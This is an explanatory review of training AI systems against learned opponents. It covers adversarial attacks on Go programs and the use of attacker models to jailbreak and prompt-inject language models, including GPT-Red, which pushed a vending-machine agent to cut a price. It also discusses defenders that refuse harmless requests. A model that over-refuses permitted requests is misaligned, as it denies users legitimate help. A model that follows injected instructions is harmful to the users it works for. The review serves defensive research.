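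Training against learned opponents could also fail. With the largest tables, coevolution without temporal-difference learning improved by only a few percentage points over the whole run, because random changes to thousands of numbers rarely helped. Coevolution can supply useful opponents only if the learner can find better strategies.

### Programs written by language models

Language models have since made this search much more effective. An algorithm can use a language model to rewrite a game-playing program's code, rather than changing numbers at random, then test the new version and keep it if it does better. Several experiments from 2026 show that the choice of opponents matters here too.

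*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a 1984 programming game. Two or more programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer, and each is written to make the others crash. The experimenters first gave a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, 1,000 attempts to improve on a single fixed opponent. They repeated this for 294 warriors written by people.

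| Warriors | Share of human warriors |
| --- | --- |
| One warrior written in a single attempt | beats 1.7% on average |
| Best of eight attempts, all taken together | beat 22.1% |
| Evolved warriors, all taken together | beat or tie with 96.3% |
| One evolved warrior | beats or ties with 27.9% on average |

So the search could find a counterstrategy to almost any given opponent, but that counterstrategy usually failed against the others. Testing only against the training opponent would have missed this.

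Kumar and colleagues then ran the search in rounds. In each round, the language model had to produce a warrior that did well against the winners of earlier rounds, and the new winner joined the list of opponents. They started from 96 different human-written warriors and tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors that the search had not used as opponents. On average, winners from later rounds beat or tied with more of these. One of the better warriors beat 80 per cent of them.

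Training each new warrior against all earlier winners, instead of only the latest, reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among three warriors by 77 per cent. But warriors trained only against the latest winner also came to beat a wider range of opponents. Part of this improvement may come from the extra search, since each round builds on the winners of all the rounds before it.

In a capture-the-flag game between two teams of three boats, *Beyond Static Evaluation* compares three systems that start from the same four handwritten programs. Two of them, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, train against a fixed set of opponents. The third, FAMOU, adds each new champion to the set. These are the win rates after 400 rounds of rewriting with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three runs:

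| System | Five opponents seen in training | Five unseen opponents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FAMOU | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | 69% | 31% |

FAMOU was slightly worse than ShinkaEvolve against the opponents they had both trained on, and far better against new ones. The growing set of opponents may explain this, but so may two other features that the rival systems lack. FAMOU gives more weight to the opponent that is hardest for its champion, and it checks promising programs with 20 games per opponent instead of 3.

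The experimenters switched off one feature at a time. FAMOU's score, which combines win rate and winning margin, was 0.521 with all features on. It fell to 0.450 without the growing set of opponents, to 0.424 without the extra weight for the hardest opponent, and to 0.385 without the longer checks. They ran each test only once, with a different language model, and the effect of the growing set was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). FAMOU also used more computation than its rivals. The comparison therefore shows that the whole system generalises better, but not how much its changing opponents contribute.

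The longer checks mattered because scores from three games per opponent were almost unrelated to scores from 20 to 40 games (rank correlation 0.11). Even against good opponents, a learner gets little useful information if it plays too few games.

Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, controlled for more of these differences. In their game, a language model writes both solvers for packing and routing problems and generators that produce problems the solvers handle badly. The system stores every solver and generator it finds, and trains each new solver against a mixture of the stored generators, as PSRO does with stored strategies. The comparison method, EoH, searches for solvers in the same way but trains them on problems from one fixed source.

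The next table gives the gap between each method's solutions and a reference value, usually the best possible or best known solution. Lower is better.

| Test problems | Fixed training problems | Evolving generators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packing, similar to the fixed training problems | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Packing, hard set in random order | 8.40% | 8.06% |
| Packing, hard set with the smallest items first | 40.02% | 12.45% |
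| Shortest round trip, randomly placed cities | 0.27% | 0.05% |
| Shortest round trip, over 1,000 cities | 4.20% | 3.00% |
| Delivery routes, large varied set | 25.71% | 13.65% |

When the smallest items came first, the solver trained on fixed problems did no better than two classic textbook rules, and all three had a gap of 40.02 per cent. This order can trap a solver that has to place each item before seeing the next. In one run, a generator produced items that were easy to pack at first but left small, scattered spaces that later items could not use. The system then found a solver that packed early items less tightly to keep more useful space for later ones.

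Ke and colleagues also tested whether variety alone was enough. Solvers trained on a fixed mixture of city maps, including clustered, grid-like and ring-shaped ones, did better than those trained on the single fixed source. So did a version in which solvers and generators competed but the system kept only the latest of each. Both approaches did worse than the full method, especially on the larger and more structured maps. The full method also did better when computing time was equal.

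The full method always drew a small share of its training problems from the original fixed source to keep the early rounds stable. Similarly, coevolution in the Othello experiments did better when some opponents were random.

### Attacks on Go programs trained by self-play

Self-play trains a learner against opponents of its own strength, and it has produced Go programs far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, and showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that such a program can still lack defences that amateurs easily find.

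A second program, the adversary, trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary could also use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. Since an untrained adversary would lose every game, it began against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

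The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, which means choosing moves directly from its neural network without looking ahead. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player. The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

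Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while this could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained against the repaired program, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and the resulting adversary won by a different method. In this cyclic attack, the adversary lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures the whole group. The table shows how often the attack worked when KataGo searched more positions per move.

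| Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

(The first two rows are for KataGo with the repair and the last two for KataGo without it.)

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions. Searching more positions helps, but it is not a practical defence because searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

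The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. It wins because KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups, and typically estimates its own chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90 per cent of the time. The researcher even won after giving the program a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

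Random opponents would have been very unlikely to reveal this weakness, because the attack takes a long series of coordinated moves. Self-play missed it because KataGo was playing against itself, so its opponent misjudged the same positions and had no reason to aim for them.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both also superhuman, and human players have beaten several others with cyclic attacks. One suspected cause was that these programs all use convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. An adversary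 trained against this program won 78 per cent of games, even when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely remaining cause, because an opponent that reasons exactly like the learner may discourage exploration.

Some failures of self-play have little to do with the opponents. In ordinary Nim, players take any number of objects from one of several heaps, and the winning move depends on whether certain counts over all the heaps are odd or even. Bei Zhou and Søren Riis reported in 2022 that learners in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for chess, Go and shogi, master Nim only when there are few heaps. They attribute this to neural networks' difficulty in learning whether a count is odd or even, a difficulty that stronger opponents would not remove.

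### Training against the attacks

Training can include opponents whose only task is to find weaknesses. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, described in 2019, trained in a league of programs. Its main agents learned to beat the whole league, while others, called exploiters, trained to beat the main agents or to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. Exploiters did not have to be good all-round players. Wang and colleagues suggest that such leagues may be more robust than ordinary self-play, though they need more computation.

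Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, proposed training several agents at the same time, with each one playing whichever of the others is currently hardest for it to beat. In games including Gomoku and simulated sumo wrestling, they report better results than with the usual opponents, which are the agent's latest version, its best version or a random earlier version.

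In Go, KataGo's developers began with a fixed set of example positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games started from these positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move.

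But the adversary could train further as well. After more training against the improved KataGo, it won 47 per cent of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, using a slightly different cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues continued the contest with later versions:

- Against a version from December 2023, a further-trained cyclic adversary won 65 per cent of its games at 4,096 positions per move.
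- Another adversary beat the same version in 91 per cent of games at 512 positions per move. It used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Its training took 6 per cent of the computation used for KataGo.
- KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training games in February 2024. A new cyclic adversary then won 56 per cent of its games against the version from May 2024, even at 65,536 positions per move.

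The May 2024 version is the latest one in these tests, so the win rates say nothing direct about today's KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues also alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. During KataGo's training, 18 per cent of its games were against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest were self-play, so that it would not lose its general skill.

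In each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95 per cent of the time when searching 256 positions per move. It did not forget how to beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, because its training data still included games against them.

The ninth adversary nevertheless won 42 per cent of its games against the final KataGo when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The adversary had used about a quarter as much computation as KataGo. All the adversaries in the series used cyclic attacks that differed in details such as the size and location of the ring or the stones inside it. A human player would find these attacks about equally easy to stop, but KataGo did not apply what it had learned from one to the next.

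For a stricter test, Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. It started from an early version of the original adversary, before it had discovered the cyclic attack, and found its own cyclic attack. With less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the final KataGo, it won 81 per cent of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It won only 4 per cent when KataGo searched 4,096, and more training did not raise that figure. The original adversary's success had quickly extended to higher levels of search against the undefended KataGo, so the nine rounds did make KataGo harder to attack.

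Training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, and defending against any fixed attack needed little. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if researchers could find varied attacks with much less computation. They also suggest methods such as PSRO, which might discover the attacks during training, and defences that keep adapting while an opponent searches for a weakness.

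## Language models trained against fixed attacks and against learned attackers

Developers of language models face a contest much like the one between KataGo and its adversaries. They train a model to resist an attack, and then somebody finds another. Many developers now build this contest into training as a game between an attacker, which writes inputs meant to make a model misbehave, and a defender, the model that must resist them.

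### Adversarial training as a game

A round of the game usually goes like this:

1. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting dangerous instructions out of the defender, and writes an input.
2. The defender answers.
3. A judge, usually another language model or a short program, decides whether the defender misbehaved.
4. The defender earns a reward for behaving well. If the attacker is learning too, it earns one for making the defender fail.

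Reinforcement learning then adjusts each learning model so that it more often does what earned a reward.

Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while working for somebody else. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack works.

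A defender that refused every request would never lose to a jailbreak, but it would be useless. Most training therefore mixes in harmless requests and penalizes the defender for refusing them. Many methods also let the attacker rewrite harmless requests so that they look suspicious. A low attack success rate means little unless we also know how many harmless requests the defender accepts.

The attacks can come from a fixed set that the developers collected beforehand or from a frozen attacker, a model that writes a new input every round but doesn't learn from the results. Like a random opponent, a frozen attacker draws from a mixture of attacks that never changes. A learned attacker changes as the defender improves.

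Training against a fixed set of attacks takes little compute and makes experiments easy to repeat, but the set is tiny compared with the number of texts an attacker could write. Training rewards the defender for resisting those particular attacks, which it may do just by recognising their wording. The defender can then do almost perfectly in training and still fail against an attack that works differently.

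### Twelve defences against attackers that adapt

A defence's success rate against a fixed set of attacks is an average over one particular mixture of opponents. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured something closer to the worst case by attacking 12 published defences with methods that adjust to each one. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers.

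In each of Nasr and colleagues' attacks, the attacker repeatedly produces candidate inputs, tries them on the defended model, and uses the scores to produce better ones. One version uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the inputs. Another uses an evolutionary algorithm in which a language model makes the mutations, and a third uses the defender's internal gradients. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

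The table shows how often the automated attacks succeeded against ten of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| RPO | adds an instruction tuned on known attacks | 98% |
| Spotlighting | marks the text the model should trust | above 95% |
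| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after untrusted text | above 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | filter out suspicious inputs | above 90% |
| PIGuard | filters out suspicious inputs | 71% |
| MELON | runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76% |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against AI agents, succeeded 2 per cent of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The attack success rate against MELON rose to 95 per cent when the attacker knew how the defence worked.

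Circuit Breakers, MetaSecAlign and a third defence called StruQ train models to resist attacks produced with a mixture of hand-written rules and automatic optimisation. Their designers hoped this resistance would carry over to other attacks, but it didn't. Against StruQ, the learned attacker succeeded in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. They compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on attacks computed in advance also failed quickly. Only training that searched for new attacks at every step made those classifiers meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of attack that the search covered.

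The defence Data Sentinel uses a detector trained to notice when an input diverts it from its task, with an objective that accounts for attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues still got past the detector and made the protected model do a different task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as it did with no defence. Their attack redefined the task instead of openly replacing it. The training probably had not covered attacks of this kind.

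The human contestants, as a group, were better attackers than the programs. On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the contestants together succeeded in every case. This compares hundreds of people with one method, so it is weak evidence of how well the average person would do, but real attackers can pool their efforts in the same way.

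The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one with its original paper's procedure. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, against filters, the filter's confidence scores, which is more than many real attackers have. They acknowledge that a filter that fails this test can still stop crude attacks. Since they attacked finished defences, their results don't show how much training against a learned attacker would have improved those defences.

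### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI has tested this directly. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attacker of the same name that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections and then used to make its own products more robust.

GPT-Red can change only what a realistic outsider could change, typically a single result that the defender gets back from a tool, or a few unprotected files. It normally sees the user's latest message and the text it is allowed to alter. Each round of training goes through these steps:

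1. The system picks a task, the files that go with it, and one defender out of a varied group.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking private data or deleting files.
3. The attacker develops an attack and tries out drafts on the defender.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and the attacker then gets no reward.
5. The system inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its work from that point.
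6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

OpenAI builds most of these rounds from ordinary training tasks, such as browsing, reading email or writing code. The models therefore face attacks in the kinds of work they already do, and the range of attacks can grow with the range of tasks.

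In step 3, the attacker tests its drafts with a tool. It writes a draft into a file and sends it to the defender, and the tool returns what the defender did, often the probabilities the defender gave to its words, and comments from judge models. The attacker can then edit the draft and try again, or write a program that produces many variants. This feedback gives the attacker much more information than a win or a loss. Even if every draft fails, the probabilities can show which came closest.

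Wallace and colleagues tested the value of this feedback with an attacker that did not learn. With the same number of queries, the attacker either wrote independent attacks or improved its attacks step by step. More queries helped both methods, but step-by-step improvement worked better, especially when the attacker had many queries.

### Frozen attackers, trained attackers and groups of defenders

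The most useful experiment for judging learned opponents compares three attackers. In all three conditions, the defender was a small model from the GPT-5 series. It had an instruction that it must follow, such as keeping a number secret, and the attacker wrote a message with less authority that tried to make it break the instruction. The attackers were:

- a frozen language model, prompted to write attacks
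- a frozen language model that could also refine its attacks with the query tool
- an attacker that trained together with the defender

Wallace and colleagues then tested the defenders on attacks that weren't part of their training. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. They show this in a graph but don't state the size of the gap, so the experiment supports little beyond the direction of the effect. It also covered only one family of models and one type of task.

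During the joint training, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose when the attacker found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Simple attempts to override instructions appeared early, and more elaborate attacks, including some that imitate the defender's own reasoning, appeared only later. Wallace and colleagues also tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better against almost all the defenders, so there was little sign of the cycling and forgetting that affect some coevolutionary algorithms.

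Training only the attacker worked less well. These attackers did well against the defender they had trained against but worse against others, and they were more likely to keep using one kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues mention this result without publishing the data.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in much smaller models in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. They trained one attacker against a fixed defender and another against a defender that was also learning, then had a language model sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against the fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30 per cent of the other's attacks. They calculated an effective number of tactics of 1.9 for the first attacker and 4.6 for the second.

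Training the defender alongside the attacker doesn't always keep the attacker from settling on a narrow class of attacks. This still happened often in OpenAI's early experiments, which used a single defender. OpenAI addressed it by training the attacker against many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack. No single approach works on all of them, so the attacker has to find each one's weaknesses.

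Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it found against each one on the other eight. Many of the attacks didn't transfer, so the attacker had tailored them to particular models. Similarly, most of the Core War programs that evolved against one opponent at a time lost to other opponents. But a single attacker learned to produce all of the specialised attacks on the nine defenders, which makes it more useful as a training opponent.

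None of the nine defenders was learning, so the attacks varied because the defenders differed. The experiment measured how specialised the attacks were, but not how robust a defender would become by training against them.

### GPT-5.6 and attacks it had not seen

OpenAI built the full version of GPT-Red by training GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, against GPT-5.5 itself and a range of earlier models. The training took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's main products. GPT-Red did well in situations it had not trained on. In scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, it succeeded far more often than the human contestants had. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it could write only one attack, and better with the query tool. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation,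 it achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red generated. This differs from the joint training described above because GPT-Red had learned to attack GPT-5.6's predecessors. The adaptation took place from one product to the next, with each new model since GPT-5.2 training on attacks from an earlier version of GPT-Red.

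OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 included several kinds of attack that its training had left out:

- **Stronger attacks.** OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.
- **New tasks.** It held back one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding.
- **A live attacker.** GPT-Red attacked the model in the scenarios from the public contest and could use its query tool.
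- **Human attacks.** OpenAI replayed successful attacks from the contest.

On the stronger attacks and the new tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test and 89 per cent in the best one. GPT-Red's live attacks succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time, and their success rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3. With one grading error corrected, GPT-5.6 resisted all of the human attacks. Resistance improved most against attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning, rising from 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 95.9 per cent for GPT-5.6.

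OpenAI made these measurements on its own model, mostly with its own attacker. It doesn't compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-5.1 is a weak substitute because the two models differ in many other ways. The 4 per cent figure comes from an attacker that could adapt its drafts but had not trained against GPT-5.6. A new version of GPT-Red trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test. In Go, an adversary that no longer beat KataGo began winning again after further training. Wallace and colleagues also say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks through images and attacks spread over several messages.

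### Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame

Three academic methods train attackers and defenders together on small open models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They differ in the players they use and how they score the game.

Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A classifier then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The game is zero-sum, so one side gains exactly what the other loses. The attacker wins by getting a harmful answer or a refusal of a harmless request. Both roles also earn small rewards for using the right format, and the attacker earns one for keeping the request's original intent. Liu and colleagues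 justify the design with a theorem about the game's equilibrium.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models for the attacker and the defender, because Wen and colleagues think opposite goals interfere with each other in a single set of weights. The rewards are zero-sum, apart from a format reward for the attacker. The models take turns, with one frozen while the other trains. Ordinary models often refuse to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first train the attacker on examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request.

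AdvGame also has two models, but it isn't zero-sum. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, point out that in a zero-sum game the attacker can win by making the defender write gibberish, which counts as a bad answer to any request. In AdvGame, the attacker instead gains when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so gibberish doesn't help it. The judge is different too. It picks the better of two answers, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable than scoring each one.

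| | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | AdvGame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | one for both roles | two | two |
| Zero-sum | yes, apart from small extra rewards | yes, apart from a format reward | no |
| Training | both roles together | in turns | both models together |
| Judge | labels each answer | labels each answer | compares two answers |

All three papers report large improvements over their starting models. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful requests, MAGIC lowered the attack success rate of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 36.5 to 2.3 per cent. But almost any safety training lowers this rate, so testing whether a learned attacker helps requires comparing the result with the same defender trained in the same way against attacks that don't adapt.

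### Comparisons with attacks that don't adapt

All three papers compare training against fixed opponents with training against learned attackers, but their fixed opponents differ. Liu and colleagues trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks. Wen and colleagues froze their attacker after its initial training on rewriting. Paulus and colleagues used a "fixed" attacker that learned only to produce the right format, not to attack better.

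The next table gives the results on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look suspicious. The papers use different judges, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Method and model | Attack success: before training | Attacks that don't adapt | Learned attacker | Harmless requests accepted: attacks that don't adapt | Learned attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
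| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1% | 12.7% | 19.8% | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% | | 94.4% |

(The Self-RedTeam figures are for the version that also trains on ordinary conversations, which keeps the model useful.)

Training against a learned attacker worked better than training against fixed attacks in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. In Self-RedTeam, the defender trained on fixed attacks soon became nearly perfect against them but, as one would expect, overfit and did worse on other tests. But on DAN, a collection of widely shared jailbreaks, the two defenders did about equally well, with attack success rates of 10.4 and 10.6 per cent. Self-RedTeam without the ordinary conversations took 44 to 48 per cent longer to train than the version with fixed attacks.

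MAGIC reports the opposite result on attack success. The defender trained against a frozen attacker resisted more attacks than the one trained against a learned attacker, but it also refused more harmless requests. The difference was larger on plainly worded harmless requests, of which the defender accepted 81.2 per cent after training against the frozen attacker and 94.5 per cent after training against the learned one. The Llama 3.1 model showed the same trade-off more strongly. After training against the frozen attacker, 2.8 per cent of attacks succeeded and the model accepted 68.0 per cent of suspicious-looking harmless requests. After training against the learned attacker, the figures were 28.1 and 95.6 per cent.

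Wen and colleagues conclude that a learned attacker gives the better balance, because without one the defender drifts towards refusing too much. This is plausible, since their attacker also disguises harmless requests, which the defender must learn to tell from real attacks. But the experiment doesn't show which method is more robust at the same refusal rate. A defender that refuses more will usually block more attacks, so a fair comparison would require both defenders to refuse equally often.

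They also trained a defender without any attacker, on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests. In the test, the Qwen model accepted 99.6 per cent of the plainly worded harmless requests but only 49.6 per cent of the harmless requests that looked like attacks. Its training had included no harmless requests that looked suspicious. Training against even a frozen attacker raised the second figure to 91.6 per cent, so a large part of the benefit came from having any attacker at all.

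The learned attacker's starting point also mattered. When Wen and colleagues skipped the initial training on rewriting and let the attacker learn only from the game, the defender accepted 87.6 per cent of the suspicious-looking harmless requests, fewer than with the frozen attacker. Coevolution in Othello likewise needed a learner that could find better strategies.

In AdvGame, training the attacker mattered less than two technical choices. The full method had an attack success rate of 8.5 per cent on WildJailbreak, and freezing the attacker raised it to 16.6 per cent. With the attacker still training, the rate was 30.8 per cent when the judge scored each answer separately instead of comparing two. It was 49.5 per cent when the newest version of each model, instead of a running average of recent versions, generated the training examples.

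These comparisons are limited because they test the defenders on collections of existing prompts. Such tests can show whether a defender copes with unfamiliar attacks, but not how it would do against an attacker that looks for its particular weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues tested this in Go by training a new adversary against the final KataGo. The equivalent for language models would be to train a new attacker, with equal resources, against both the defender trained on frozen attacks and the one trained on learned attacks.

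### Comparisons with the untrained model

In their tests with adaptive attacks, the papers compare their defenders with the original model and with other methods, but not with a defender trained against a frozen attacker. The results therefore show how robust the finished models are, but not how much of that robustness came from training against a learned attacker.

Paulus and colleagues used three known attack methods on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In PAIR and TAP, a language model keeps revising its attack in response to the defender's answers. GCG uses the defender's gradients to find strings of characters, often unreadable, that make the defender comply.

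| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

AdvGame's advantage is large against readable attacks but disappears against GCG. Its attacker writes only natural language, so the defender never trained against unreadable strings like GCG's. This fits the results for image classifiers, where training helped against the kinds of attack that the search covered.

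Refusals of harmless requests rose more on the Llama model. After training with AdvGame, it accepted 69.9 per cent of the suspicious-looking harmless requests in WildJailbreak, down from 98.8 per cent. Paulus and colleagues also trained this model with Self-RedTeam, using its published code, and measured 72.8 per cent, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 93.6 per cent. The judges and training runs differ, so it is unclear which figure is more representative, and the gap is a reason for caution when comparing results between papers.

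Wen and colleagues report smaller gains against the strongest attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo, which collects successful strategies and reuses them, succeeded on 75.0 per cent of test requests against the original Qwen model and 54.7 per cent after MAGIC training. X-Teaming, which attacks through conversations of several messages, succeeded at least once in ten attempts for 94.9 per cent of harmful requests before training and 85.4 per cent after. Self-RedTeam's own tests with X-Teaming showed a similar fall for the same model, from 88 to 80 per cent. Training with learned attackers has made these models harder to attack, but a persistent attacker still usually succeeds.

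By then, MAGIC's own attacker did no better than an untrained attacker against MAGIC's defender. It tried one rewritten request on each of several models. Against the original Qwen model it succeeded 58.0 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for the untrained attacker. Against MAGIC's defender it succeeded 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 10.5 per cent for the untrained attacker. Wen and colleagues describe the game as having stabilised. But X-Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded against the defender, which shows that it still had weaknesses that MAGIC's attacker had stopped finding. Self-play in Go had similarly left KataGo with undetected weaknesses.

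In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a single model as both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game, as Self-RedTeam does, and add a store of past failures. The system saves attacks that succeed against the defender and replays them later, giving priority to cases that the model handles badly or has rarely revisited. It deletes a case once the model handles it well. The store serves a similar purpose to the archives in coevolution.

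On a Qwen2.5 model, the success rate of PAIR attacks was 2.4 per cent with the full method and 5.5 per cent without the store. It was 6.9 per cent without the shared model, so sharing weights helped in this study, contrary to the expectation behind MAGIC and AdvGame. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* mainly compares its method with other defences, not with a frozen attacker. Its attack success rates are also far lower than those for MAGIC or AdvGame under the same kinds of attack, which may be partly because the test requests and judges differ.

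### Work from autumn 2026

More recent papers also address the narrowing of attacks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (November 2026) studies it in a game where the attacker trains twice as often as the defender. The attacker always starts from the same 96 harmful requests and writes 16 attacks for each. Each successful attack becomes a training example that teaches the defender to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer. Other examples teach it to keep answering harmless requests as it did before training. *DACE* (November 2026) makes attack diversity an explicit aim of the joint training.

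*Peer Pressure* (2026) applies evolving populations of attackers and defenders to code security, where running the code can verify whether an attack works. This removes one source of error in the other methods, since a language model acting as judge can be fooled. Nasr and colleagues found automatic judges unreliable enough that they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

*ACEA* (September 2026) notes that attackers in this field usually train or tune against one fixed target, while in newer methods the attacker and defender adapt to each other. Neither approach, it observes, lets any attacker meet any defender on equal terms, so it provides an arena for such matches. Similar tournaments exposed the Othello players that had specialised in beating a single fixed opponent.

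## What an equilibrium between attacker and defender guarantees

Liu and colleagues proved that in the game behind Self-RedTeam, the defender answers every prompt safely if neither it nor the attacker can gain by changing strategy alone. But nobody has shown that training language models reaches this equilibrium.

### The theorem and its proof

In the theorem's game, the judge gives each answer a score between −1 and 1. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one. There are three assumptions:

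- An unsafe answer scores −1.
- A safe answer scores at least 0.
- The defender can always refuse, and a refusal scores 0.

Liu and colleagues consider the last one realistic because the reward models in ordinary safety training rate helpfulness as well as harm, so a refusal is rated safe but unhelpful.

The proof supposes that the theorem is false and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt x.
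2. An attacker that sent only x would hold the defender to an average of −1. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must serve it at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium average is −1 too.
3. A defender that refused everything would average 0 against the same attacker.
4. The defender could therefore gain by switching to refusals, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

This assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Language models usually pick their words at random, so one prompt can get many answers. The same four steps then show only that the defender's *expected* score on every prompt is at least 0. Suppose its safe answers to some prompt score r, its unsafe answers score −1, and it answers unsafely with probability p. Then (1 − p)r − p ≥ 0, so p can be as high as r/(1 + r).

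| Score of the safe answers (r) | Highest possible share of unsafe answers |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |

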